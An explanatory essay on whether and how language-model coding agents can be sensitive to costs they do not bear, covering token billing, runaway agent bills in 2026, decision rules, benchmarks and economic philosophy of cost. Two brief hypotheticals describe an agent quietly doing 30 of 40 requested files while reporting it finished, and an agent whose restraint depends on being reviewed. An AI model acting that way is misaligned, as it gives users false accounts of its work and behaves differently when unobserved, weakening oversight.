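# What cost-sensitivity would mean for a language model that bears no costs itself

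## Who pays when a language model works

Cost-sensitivity is a disposition to do less of something as its cost to someone rises, and more as that cost falls, when the benefit stays the same. People mostly acquire it by paying for things, as when a driver who buys the fuel notices its price. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, buys nothing, earns no wage and does not get tired of waiting, yet its choices determine how much of other people's money, computing capacity, time and later work a task uses. This matters most with coding agents, which write and change software over many steps with little supervision. Many companies badly underestimated their bills for these agents in 2026.

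### Tokens, the agent loop and the harness

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of one. Providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, usually charge by the token, and charge more for what the model writes than for what it reads. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on public sale in late 2026, lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers counts as writing.

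An agent is a language model that works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder or run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. One user request can set off hundreds of these steps.

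The expense comes from resending the whole prompt, including the accumulated history, at every step, because the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds d more, a run of n steps reads nP + dn(n−1)/2 tokens in total, and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the prompt starts at 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, of which the model wrote 500. After 100 steps the model has read 11.9 million tokens, though the history is only about 220,000 tokens long. At Fable 5.2's prices, the reading costs $95 and the writing costs $2.

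Providers reduce this cost by caching the results of processing the earlier part of the prompt, which they can reuse as long as that part has not changed by a single token. Bolin notes that the computation then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reading from the cache, a fortieth of the normal price, which cuts the cost of reading in the example from $95 to about $4 (leaving aside any charge for storing the cache). The bill still grows faster than the number of steps, because each step rereads a longer history. Doubling the run to 200 steps triples the cost of reading, to about $12, if the harness never shortens the history.

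The saving is also easy to lose. In its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic warns that the first message after a long enough break misses the cache, so the model must process the full history again. For customers who pay by the token, the default limit is five minutes. At the end of the example run, a user who took a longer break would pay $1.74 instead of four cents to have the model reread the history, even though the task is the same.

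### Four costs and the people who bear them

The most visible cost of an agent's run is money. The run also occupies computers that other customers want to use, keeps someone waiting, and may leave code that somebody will have to maintain.

| Cost | Who bears it | When it falls | What sign of it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | User, employer or provider, depending on the contract | During the run, though the payer may learn of it days later | None, unless someone puts a price or a running total in the prompt |
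| Computing capacity | The provider, and other customers who run into limits | During the run | None while capacity lasts |
| Waiting time | The user, and anyone who needs the result | During the run | Little: a time stamp, or a command that times out |
| Later maintenance | Whoever must read, fix or extend the code | Weeks to years afterwards | Only the present state of the code |

The software around a model often has cost information that the model doesn't see. Claude Code computes a dollar figure from the token counts and shows it to the user on request. Bolin lists the contents of Codex's opening prompt as permissions, instructions, tool definitions, the working folder and the type of command line, with no price or balance. People can also lack current cost information. Alerts from cloud computing companies trail actual spending by about a day, according to InfoQ (2026), and an agent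 can spend thousands of dollars in that time.

In the spring of 2026, capacity at GitHub was limited enough that some customers' long sessions restricted what others could use. GitHub hosts software projects and sells a coding assistant called Copilot, which makes it an operator, a business that deploys models in its own product. When it announced new billing rules, GitHub (2026) wrote that it had changed its plans for individuals and paused some sales to businesses to protect reliability and performance. It promised to loosen usage limits once the new billing was in place. Long sessions can also restrict colleagues' use within a firm, where they share a limit on tokens per minute.

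Waiting also has a market price. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to two and a half times as fast and costs double the normal rate. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* lists a half-price rate for jobs that do not need an immediate answer. Maintenance has no such listed price, and the work usually falls on people who had no part in the run.

### How the contract moves the bill

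A developer who buys tokens directly pays about $6 for the hundred-step run above with caching, writing included, and would pay $97 if caching failed at every step. Each extra file the agent opens adds to the developer's bill and to the provider's revenue, which gives the two sides different interests in how long a run lasts.

Under a flat fee, the same run may add nothing to what the user pays. Until June 2026, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a Copilot subscriber the same amount, and GitHub absorbed much of the extra cost of the longer session. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reports using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, on plans that cost $100 each. The $900 gap is based on list prices, so it overstates the provider's loss if running the model costs less than the list price.

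Flat-fee plans still limit usage, though. On Anthropic's plans for teams and enterprises, each member has an allowance that refills on a five-hour and a weekly cycle. A wasteful run early in the week adds nothing to the subscriber's bill, but the allowance may run out later that week, and they must then wait or ask for more. GitHub has since moved to a mixture of flat fees and usage-based pricing. From June 1, 2026, its $10 plan still costs $10, but the fee now buys $10 of credit, which token use draws down at published rates. For business customers, the administrator decides whether to allow further spending or stop usage when the pool of credit runs out.

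When an employee sets an agent to work, the employer pays for the task. In the first half of 2026, some employers even rewarded heavy use. Workers at Uber and Meta could compare their AI use on leaderboards, and Amazon was pushing its staff to use as many tokens as possible, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. Under such incentives, neither the model nor the employee had much reason to economise.

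### Company bills and runaway agents in 2026

Uber is the best-documented case of what followed. In April, Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Uber's chief technology officer had already used up the year's AI budget. Firmer evidence came in June, when an Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company now limited every employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Willison calculated that an engineer who reached the cap on two tools would cost Uber $36,000 a year in tokens, about 11% of the median pay package for its US software engineers.

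The most striking figure of the year has much weaker support. In August, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Amazon had reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without caps. In May, Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) had given the same sum and the same lack of caps, but attributed the account to an unnamed AI consultant speaking about an unnamed client. The sum is hard to reconcile with ordinary use. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in large organisations at $150 to $250 per developer per month, so $500 million would cover at least two million developers. Even at Uber's cap of $1,500, more than 300,000 people would have to spend to the limit. The story may be true of some extraordinary month, but it is poor evidence of what companies generally pay.

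Less dramatic reports give better evidence that the problem is general. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on leaked messages and internal dashboards from half a dozen companies. At one of them, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month, and managers were pleading with staff to choose less powerful models. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that bills were rising while the price of a token was falling. Both can happen at once if people give agents more and longer tasks. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that an agent needs between 5 and 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot exchange.

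Two small cases show how these charges build up more clearly than the corporate totals do, because the people who paid described what happened. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, the technology journalist Albergotti (2026) describes returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. A Codex agent on a home computer had been stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data, and the bill came to just under $500. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, told Lichtenberg that a weekend of coding with Claude cost $1,000, which Jenkins discovered over dinner. Jenkins had been directing the session by phone and blamed part of the waste on conversations that had drifted.

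Both had set their accounts to refill automatically. Without the refills, Albergotti's agent would have stopped after a few dollars, when the balance ran out. Nothing else in the arrangement would have stopped it, because the loop had no other connection to the money.

### What the model lacks and what it has

A person who ran up such a bill would eventually have to explain it to a manager or see it on a bank statement. A language model doesn't bear the costs it causes in any of the usual ways. It has no wage that slow or wasteful work could put at risk, and no wealth or budget of its own; the balance that kept refilling was Albergotti's. It doesn't get tired, so the fiftieth pass over the same data is no harder to begin than the first. It doesn't face the consequences later either, because each new session starts from a new prompt, which contains nothing about what the last session spent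 or broke unless a person or a piece of software has added it.

The model does have a limited context window and a limited number of steps during a run. The context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in a single call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. When the history grows past a set threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which can lose details. Reading a long log file now therefore leaves less room for something the model may need later. The harness also sets a maximum number of steps, after which it ends the loop.

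These limits are real, but they are a poor stand-in for the costs in the table. A context window holds the same number of tokens whether a million of them cost $8 or, in fast mode, $16. Saving space in the window will often save money as well, since a shorter history costs less to read again. But an agent that conserved only what was scarce for itself could be very expensive for whoever pays, because it can keep its own window clear by handing work to other agents, each with its own window. Anthropic estimates that teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the members plan before they act.

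Sensitivity to those other costs has to come from somewhere else, and it could take three forms. Training could give the model a lasting preference for cheaper ways of reaching the same result. The prompt could state prices or a budget, and the model could reason about whether the next step is worth the cost to the person paying. Or people could hold down the cost from outside with spending caps, step limits and effort settings, whatever the model is disposed to do.

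## What it means to be sensitive to a cost

Cost-sensitivity concerns what an agent would have done at a different price, so a single choice can't show it. An agent that skips a test may be saving its user money, but it may also skip every test or have overlooked this one. To find out, somebody has to raise the cost, leave everything else the same, and see whether the agent becomes less likely to act. Likelihood matters because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead an agent to run a test one time and skip it the next.

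### A rule for deciding on one more step

The definition gives the direction in which behaviour should move, but not how far. For that, decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a simple rule. An agent should take a step if

Δp × V > C

Here Δp is the probability of success if the agent takes the step minus the probability if it doesn't. V is the value of success, or how much better off the user is if the task succeeds than if it fails. C is the step's total cost to everyone, in the same unit as V.

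A tool that helps on average doesn't help on every task, so its gain is easy to overestimate. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, point out that a tool can add nothing where the model would have done perfectly well alone, and it can also do harm. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write 500 short descriptions of things that people had mentioned in real chats, with and without a web search. Searching improved 44% of the descriptions that were weak or middling without it, but made 32% of the good ones worse, which would be a loss even if the search were free. Spending more on coding runs can be just as unproductive. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off.

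Suppose a coding agent has finished a change and can run an extra test suite, a batch of automatic checks that costs $0.40 and takes six minutes. The suite has a 3% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cost the user $50. If fixing the fault costs nothing once the suite has caught it, the expected gain is 0.03 × $50, or $1.50. Whether to run the suite depends on who is waiting and what is at stake.

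| Situation | Expected gain | Cost | Run the suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting money alone | $1.50 | $0.40 | Yes |
| User waiting, at $30 an hour | $1.50 | $3.40 | No |
| User asleep | $1.50 | $0.40 | Yes |
| User waiting, but the fault would cost $5,000 | $150 | $3.40 | Yes |

When a user is waiting, the agent should run the suite only if the user's time is worth less than $11 an hour. At $30 an hour, the fault would have to cost more than about $113 to justify the wait.

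The estimates matter as much as the rule. If the true chance of catching a fault were 7%, the agent should run the suite even at $30 an hour. An agent that estimated the chance at 3% would wrongly skip it, even though it weighed the costs correctly. Models can misjudge such chances badly. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how sure it was of its answers to factual questions. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced that gap to 3 points.

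Researchers sometimes state the cost as a discount on the reward instead of a sum of money. In the same experiment, the model could answer from memory or look something up first, and a look-up multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor γ between 0.1 and 0.65. If the model is right with probability p from memory and q after a look-up, it should look something up when γq ≥ p. This is the same rule in another form, because it rearranges to q − p ≥ (1 − γ)q, which means the gain in probability must at least equal the expected loss from the discount. Qwen3-8B was right 22.6% of the time from memory and 57.8% after a look-up, so on an average question it should look something up when γ is above 0.39.

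### Traits that look like cost-sensitivity

A frugal agent spends little whatever the stakes. It would skip the suite for a $5,000 fault as readily as for a $50 one, and would skip it even if running it were free. A cost-sensitive agent runs the suite in three of the four situations above, so it can easily spend more than the frugal one. An agent can also be thorough whatever the stakes. Ding and colleagues gave agents a data file in an unknown format, which they could either check first or try to read with code. Agents without the paper's own method always made a check before their first attempt, however the researchers set the relative cost of the two options. That included an agent they had trained with rewards that took the costs into account.

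Efficiency means getting the same result from fewer resources, and it compares agents at a single price. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The ranking was much the same on the 230 problems that every model solved and the 100 that none did. GPT-5 was more efficient, but it might have used just as many tokens at ten times the price. An inefficient model could still cut back when prices rise.

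Token counts also miss part of the cost, because the price per token differs between models. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compares a small and a large model on the same tasks. The large model cost $0.035 to $0.041 per task. At the small model's price per token, it would have cost about $0.007 or less, which is similar to what the small model cost. An agent that tried to use fewer tokens but ignored their price would see little difference between the two models.

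Cost awareness is knowing or predicting what an action costs. It doesn't make a model cost-sensitive, because a model could predict its costs exactly and still act no differently. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their token use before starting, the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model guessed too low. Budget awareness was also only weakly related to task performance in BAGEN, a separate benchmark that Wang and Xu (2026) cite in *AllocBench*. An agent with only rough knowledge of costs can still be cost-sensitive if it can tell which steps cost more.

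An agent can also obey a limit without being sensitive to cost. It can keep strictly to a $10 allowance and spend all of it on a job worth $1. A cost-sensitive agent with the same allowance might stop after spending 40 cents, or ask for $12 because the job is worth it. Wang and Xu gave models an allowance of three scripts, small reusable programs, for a series of 60 maths problems of eight kinds. Three kinds came up often and five rarely, but the models weren't told which. The software enforced the limit. Between 88% and 100% of the scripts that four leading models wrote were for a kind of problem they had just encountered for the first time, when waiting for a second example would have been the better policy.

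An agent can also save tokens by doing less than the user asked without saying so. For example, an agent asked to update 40 files might update 30 and report that it has finished. It might skip more files as tokens get more expensive, which would fit the definition, but it ignores the large cost to a user who relies on the ten unchanged files. Another agent might skip the same files whatever the price of tokens. A cost-sensitive agent can stop at 30, report that, and let the user decide whether the last ten are worth paying for.

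### Six tests, from easy to hard

Cost-sensitivity comes in degrees, and an agent can have some of it without following the rule exactly. The tests below are ordered from least to most demanding.

| Test | What to change in the test-suite example | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Raise the price from $0.40 to $40 | The agent's behaviour changes at all |
| Direction | The same | It runs the suite less often |
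| Amount | Raise the price in small steps, with nobody waiting | It stops at about $1.50 |
| Consistent exchange rates | Offer the same trade of minutes for dollars in another form | It puts the same value on the user's hour |
| Unfamiliar settings | Replace the suite with, say, a paid database search | It still passes the tests above |
| Whom the cost hurts | Keep the figures and change who pays or waits | Its choice follows the harm |

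When the choice is a purchase, most models pass the first two tests. In *PriceBench* (2026), where models acted as booking agents, 21 models chose an option less often as its price rose, and two small models did not respond meaningfully. All ten models in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also chose the premium product less often as its price rose relative to the cheaper one's. With quality held constant, doubling the ratio of the two prices lowered the premium product's share of choices by 15 percentage points on average.

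A model's choices can respond to cost in the wrong direction at the extremes. In *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), six models, all since superseded, decided whether a user should accept money for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving a painful shock. Each model rejected or undervalued offers that involved no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, in at least one of these situations. The models often explained that such an offer was suspicious, which is reasonable, so the result may reflect the difficulty of changing the inconvenience without changing anything else about the offer more than a failure to respond to cost.

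The size of a model's response is much less reliable. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), small price differences were enough to sway models, and doubling the price had only a modest further effect. Two of the models that Cedro and colleagues tested would have a user wait up to five hours for about €1. Under the rule, $20 off is worth the same to the payer whether the bill is $100 or $800. Ten of the models in *PriceBench* responded roughly this way, but another ten responded to the percentage saved. An agent that responds to the percentage will pursue small savings on cheap purchases and pass up $20 on an expensive one.

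An agent's choices show how much money it would trade for time. The dollar value it puts on a minute is how much an extra minute reduces its likelihood of choosing an option, divided by how much an extra dollar does. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to travel choices. Models were generally willing to pay more on a user's behalf than people in earlier economic studies, and the prompt could shift the amounts. The older models in *Cash or Comfort?* were sometimes very inconsistent. GPT-4o's price for an hour of the user's waiting was €5.32, but €2.49 when the user described the same offer in the first person. Mixtral 8x22B's price fell from €7.95 to €0.55 when it had to give its reasoning before its answer.

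An agent that trades money for time at inconsistent rates wastes both. Suppose it spends $3 to save its user six minutes, then refuses to spend $1 to save twelve. If it had made the opposite choice each time, the user would have saved six more minutes and spent $2 less.

Wang and Xu's experiment shows that a model's sensitivity to a cost can depend on the setting. They turned their series of maths problems into a game in which coloured balls arrive one at a time. Keeping a ball earns a point for it and for every later ball of that colour, and the player can keep at most three colours. In one version, they also charged for each colour kept. With no charge, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept between 14% and 35% of new colours on first sight, depending on how many it was allowed. With a charge of 24 points, at which almost no colour was worth keeping, it kept between 1% and 6%. When given the same series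 as maths problems, where keeping a kind of problem meant writing code for it, the model kept new kinds on first sight between 85% and 100% of the time at every charge.

The same model passed the first two tests in the game but failed the first one when it had to write code. Even in the game, it failed on the amount. With three colours allowed and a charge of 24, it lost 33 points on average, when keeping nothing would have left it at zero. The tests with different charges covered only one model and 24 series of problems, but a separate training experiment had a similar result. Wang and Xu trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to wait before keeping a colour. The habit carried over when coins or arrows replaced the balls, but disappeared when maths problems did.

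The last test keeps the amount the same and changes who bears the cost. The suite might use $0.40 of free credit that expires tonight, or $0.40 from a student who has $2 left. An agent that responds only to the amount will treat the two cases alike. Wang and Xu's charges can't reveal the difference, because nobody is worse off when a model loses points in a game. Passing this test would show that the agent's choice depends on harm to a person, but would leave open whether that amounts to concern in a system that bears no costs itself.

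### Three hard cases

Many cars have an engine that shuts off at red lights to save fuel. The carmaker may well have installed this system because of fuel prices, but the car itself is not sensitive to them, because the engine shuts off in the same way whether fuel costs $1 a litre or $10.

A model that is always terse fails for the same reason, even if costs shaped its training. If its developer deducted reward for every token, and would have deducted more had tokens been more expensive, then the training responded to a cost, but the finished model may not. The same doubt applies to a result in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The researchers trained an agent to diagnose patients, deducting from its reward the cost of each test it ordered, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained a second agent with the deduction for one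 common blood test raised to 10. The second agent ordered that test in 2.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for the first, and its diagnoses were slightly less accurate. But these are two separately trained models, and neither would necessarily order fewer blood tests if the price rose after training.

The third case is a model that talks about costs but makes the same choices as before. Ding and colleagues saw something close to this in their question-answering task. Qwen3-8B sometimes mentioned the cost of a look-up in its written reasoning, but didn't consistently base its decision on that cost. Often it answered if a plausible name came to mind and looked things up otherwise, regardless of the price. A model like this can talk about costs but lacks the disposition to respond to them. A model that never mentioned money but made fewer look-ups as they became more expensive would have a better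 claim to being cost-sensitive.

### Is the behaviour enough?

Suppose an engineer connects the car's shut-off system to live fuel prices, so that the engine shuts off even at shorter stops as fuel gets more expensive. The car would now pass the tests of movement and direction and, with good tuning, the test of amount. Is it cost-sensitive, or does it just have a more sophisticated switch? Philosophers of economics have long had a similar dispute about human preferences.

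One side defends revealed preference theory, the view that preferences are just patterns in choice (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). On this view, being cost-sensitive just means choosing less of something as its cost rises, so the car counts as cost-sensitive. This definition is practical for language models because nobody has to settle what goes on inside them to apply it. The same tests also work for an agent that acquired its habits in training and one that calculates the costs in writing.

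Beck rejects the theory and gives two standard objections. One is that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado hasn't shown a liking for wasabi, and an agent that skips a $0.40 suite because it misread the price as $40 may still be weighing costs properly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that theorists need some facts about the mind to describe the options an agent is choosing between, but argues that the preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. That seems to be enough to handle the misread price, because a tester can describe the option as a suite that appears to cost $40.

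The other objection is that a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up. If cost-sensitivity is only a pattern, then "it skipped the suite because it is cost-sensitive" means little more than "it skipped the suite because it skips things like that". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work without naming a cause, by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. On that view the pattern is informative, but an engineer couldn't learn from it what to repair when it breaks down.

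Mentalists hold that preferences are real states that lead to choices. On this view, a system is sensitive to a cost only if something in it represents the cost and that representation affects what it does. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that we should accept the preferences and beliefs in our best theories of choice as real, much as physicists accept electrons. Their argument rests on economic theories of human choice, and no theory of language models is as well established. But mentalism doesn't require a humanlike mind. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of, so the representation could be a line of written reasoning, as long as the choice depends on it.

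Researchers can test that dependence. In another of Ding and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3-8B had to find a prize in one of three boxes. It could open a box, at a cost, or commit to a guess. When told how likely each box was to hold the prize, the model followed the best policy in 94% of cases if it could reason in writing, but in only 20% if it could not. The written reasoning clearly mattered here, although the same model's remarks about cost often made little difference when it answered factual questions.

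The choice between these views matters mainly for prediction. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home politely picks the medium one of three. When the large apple is gone, the guest picks the small one. Either a rule of politeness or a wish for the host's approval would explain this, but the two might lead to different choices once the host has left the room.

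Three agents might all skip the test suite while the user waits, but for different reasons. The first weighs the user's time against the risk of a fault. The second has learned to keep its runs short whenever a dollar sign appears in the prompt. The third has learned that the people who review its work dislike large bills. In ordinary use they may be indistinguishable, and a company that gives its agent the same kind of job every day only needs to test it on that job. But the second agent may go wrong when the price is written in words, and the third when nobody will review the run. A developer who wants to know how an agent will handle a cost that the tests didn't include needs some idea of which kind it is.

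The two views also disagree about who or what is sensitive to the cost. Suppose a harness removes the test command whenever the suite costs more than $1.50. The agent and harness together pass the first three tests, so on the behavioural view they are cost-sensitive as a unit. A mentalist would say that whoever chose the $1.50 limit did the weighing. For the user in the example, that limit works well overnight, but it would also block a $2 suite that might catch a $5,000 fault.

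## Whether one can weigh a cost without bearing it

An agent could pass all six tests of cost-sensitivity and still lose nothing, whichever way it chose. For a sceptic, that is a reason to deny that a language model weighs costs at all, however well it behaves. The argument runs as follows:

1. A cost is what a chooser gives up by choosing.
2. A chooser can weigh only its own costs.
3. A language model gives up nothing, whatever it chooses.
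4. So a language model has no costs to weigh, and can only imitate a chooser that does.

The conclusion would matter even to a company that cares only about behaviour, because an imitation may fail in cases unlike the ones it copies.

### Buchanan's account of cost

*Cost and Choice* (1969), by the economist James Buchanan, gives the sceptic the best available support for the first two steps. For Buchanan, the cost of a choice is the value that the chooser places on the best alternative they turn down. In an example from Essential Scholars' *Subjective Costs* (2023), someone who spends $15 on a cinema ticket gives up the lunch that the money could have bought. On Buchanan's view, the cost is a judgement in the chooser's mind, so nobody else can measure it. It can affect behaviour only at the moment of choice, since the rejected alternative never happens. It also belongs to the chooser alone,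 and Buchanan writes that it is "not possible for cost to be shifted to or imposed on others".

That sounds false, because people impose costs on each other all the time. Buchanan answers that "cost" covers two different things. A choice-influencing cost is whatever counts against an option in the chooser's mind beforehand. A choice-influenced cost is any loss that follows from the choice, whoever bears it. If a driver revs an engine at midnight, the neighbours lose sleep after the decision, so only the driver's expectation of that loss could have affected it.

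When making predictions, most economists use a looser idea of cost, which is the market value of what the same resources could have produced elsewhere. Buchanan accepts it for that purpose. This value doesn't depend on who chooses or who suffers, so a test suite that costs $0.40 costs that much whoever runs it, and a model can take the figure into account. The sceptic therefore needs Buchanan's stricter account, which is extreme. The economist William Baumol, in a review that the University of Chicago Press quotes, called it "the ultimate in subjectivist cost doctrines", though he also urged economists to learn from it.

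### The neighbour and the foxhound

One of Buchanan's examples shows that the strict account does little to help the sceptic. A fox hunter is thinking of buying another hound for $100 and expects $160 of enjoyment from it. The noise will do $45 of harm to a neighbour. The hunter cares about the neighbour and counts that harm in full. The hunter's choice-influencing cost is then $100 + $45 = $145, less than $160, so the hunter buys the hound. If the hunter expected only $140 of enjoyment, the harm to the neighbour would stop the purchase.

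The hunter bears the whole $145 in Buchanan's sense, but the neighbour has to listen to the dog. So to "bear" a cost can mean to count it as a reason against an option, or to suffer it afterwards. Buchanan's theory requires only that the chooser count it. A language model plainly doesn't suffer the cost afterwards, which is why the sceptic's argument seems convincing, but the model may still have counted the cost against the option when it chose.

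Correcting a chooser from outside can count the same harm twice. In the example, suppose the government sees that nobody has compensated the neighbour and taxes the purchase by $45. The hunter, who already counts the neighbour's loss, now faces a cost of $190 and doesn't buy, although the dog was worth more than all the harm it would do. Even a hunter who cared much less would decline if he gave the neighbour's loss a weight above $15. An agent could make the same mistake if its training had already taught it to save users' money and a developer then inflated the prices in its prompt to encourage restraint.

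Who bears a cost is a separate question from what has a mind. A sceptic might raise the second question by replying that Buchanan measures cost in lost utility, or satisfaction, which a system without a mind can't have. For a functionalist, a state that counts the user's loss against an option could be enough for weighing. Someone who thinks weighing requires feeling will disagree, but they should then deny that a model weighs costs even if it paid every bill from its own bank account.

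### Spending other people's money

People can weigh costs that fall on others, and some jobs depend on it. A trustee invests money for someone else's benefit, and a doctor who orders a scan spends an insurer's money and exposes a patient to radiation. People in such jobs vary widely in how carefully they weigh these costs, and economists have studied what makes them less careful.

In *Free to Choose*, the economists Milton and Rose Friedman sort spending by whose money it is and whom it benefits. People who buy their own groceries have reason both to economise and to get good value. Someone having lunch on an expense account wants a good lunch but has no strong reason to keep the price down. Someone who uses the account to buy another person lunch has little reason to care about either the price or the quality. The Friedmans put officials who run welfare programmes in this last position,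 with "only human kindness" to make them spend the money well. A coding agent is in much the same position, although the same user often both pays and benefits.

The Friedmans were arguing against welfare programmes and had reason to make officials look careless. Yet even they describe kindness as a motive, though a weaker and less dependable one than self-interest. Another chapter of the book, *The Power of the Market*, counts whatever people value as part of their self-interest, including a philanthropist's wish to comfort the needy. By that definition, officials who care about taxpayers' money serve their own interests when they save it.

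The economics of agency treats the problem more generally. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, open with Adam Smith's remark that company directors, who manage other people's money, can't be expected to watch it with the "same anxious vigilance" as partners watching their own. They define an agency relationship as a contract in which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do something that involves making decisions on the principal's behalf. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes act against the principal's. The principal can spend money on monitoring the agent, and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. Some loss usually remains, and the agency cost is the sum of all three:

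agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

A user who spends $20 worth of time checking an agent's runs, and still loses $15 to waste, has an agency cost of $35. If another $20 of checking would cut the waste by only $5, the user should accept the waste.

Under this theory, people gradually take less care as their stake shrinks. A manager who owns a whole company loses a dollar for every dollar wasted, while one who owns a tenth of it loses ten cents. Jensen and Meckling expect the company to be worth less in the second case, but they also explain why investors still buy shares in companies whose managers don't maximise their value. Leaving decisions to someone who doesn't bear the full loss makes the work more expensive, but often still worth paying for.

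Distance has a similar effect. Buchanan thinks people often take account of a few neighbours, as when a smoker asks permission before lighting up. The same people may drop litter in a big city without thinking about the many strangers who will walk past it. For a coding agent, the user who wrote the prompt is more like a neighbour, and the programmer who inherits the code in three years is more like one of those strangers.

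Agency theory only partly fits a language model, because Jensen and Meckling were describing people who make contracts and have interests of their own. A model doesn't want perks at the user's expense, but it can still act against the user's interests because its training rewarded too much checking or because it misjudges what a step is worth. It also has nothing to forfeit, so any bond would have to come from the company that sells it.

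The sceptic can object that the people in the human examples aren't entirely free of the costs they cause. A careless trustee may end up in court, and a wasteful doctor may get a call from the hospital's accountants. A better example is someone rewriting a will on their deathbed. They won't live to see whether a grandchild runs out of money at university, but they can still decide that preventing it is worth a smaller gift to charity. A lifetime of paying for things has taught them what running out of money is like, which may help them weigh the loss well, but they don't have to suffer this particular loss to weigh it.

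### Mental effort as a felt cost

People also bear a cost that no contract imposes, because they usually find hard thinking unpleasant. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, propose that this feeling reflects an opportunity cost. The mental processes that handle demanding work can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use. On this account, a person experiences the result of comparing the two uses as a feeling of effort, which pushes them to ease off.

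Kool and Botvinick (2014), in *A Labor/Leisure Tradeoff in Cognitive Control*, showed that people trade this cost against pay. Volunteers watched a series of faces for 40 minutes and could switch between two tasks whenever they liked. In the easy task, they pressed a button when they saw a child, and a tone signaled when to press. In the hard task, they pressed it when a face matched the one three steps earlier. Only the hard task paid, and doing it for the full session would have earned about 40 M&M's.

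In a second session, the researchers halved the number of sweets people earned for the same work, but gave each person enough free sweets at the start that dividing their time as before would leave them with the same total. On average, people spent 29% more time on the easy task and ended up with 6% fewer sweets. Each minute of mental rest now meant giving up half as many sweets, and people took more of it. The comparison covered only 18 people, but economists would expect the same response when the price of a good falls.

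Larger experiments also find that people avoid mental work. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people could choose between two versions of a task, and 65% of the time they chose the easier one, which required less switching between rules. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people picking a film to watch made little effort when all the options were attractive, but more when finding the best one mattered.

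The feeling of effort can be strong. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave up money, or even accepted physical pain, to avoid the hardest memory tasks. But Otto and colleagues aren't convinced that opportunity cost explains the feeling. If the alternative to a memory task is daydreaming, the daydream has the same value whether the task is hard or very hard, yet the very hard task feels worse. Kurzban's account could still work if a harder task leaves less spare capacity for daydreaming at the same time. As Otto and colleagues point out, whether it does work then depends on how one defines the opportunity cost.

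Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, reject the account altogether. One of their objections uses the example of a child who stops watching television and starts on homework because the teacher will otherwise be angry. The teacher's anger is a cost that affects the decision, but ignoring it to carry on watching wouldn't feel like an effort. Holton and Holton argue that effort is what people feel when they resist a signal such as hunger or fatigue. If they are right, people weigh many costs without a feeling of effort to represent them, so the sceptic can't conclude from a model's lack of that feeling that it is unable to weigh costs.

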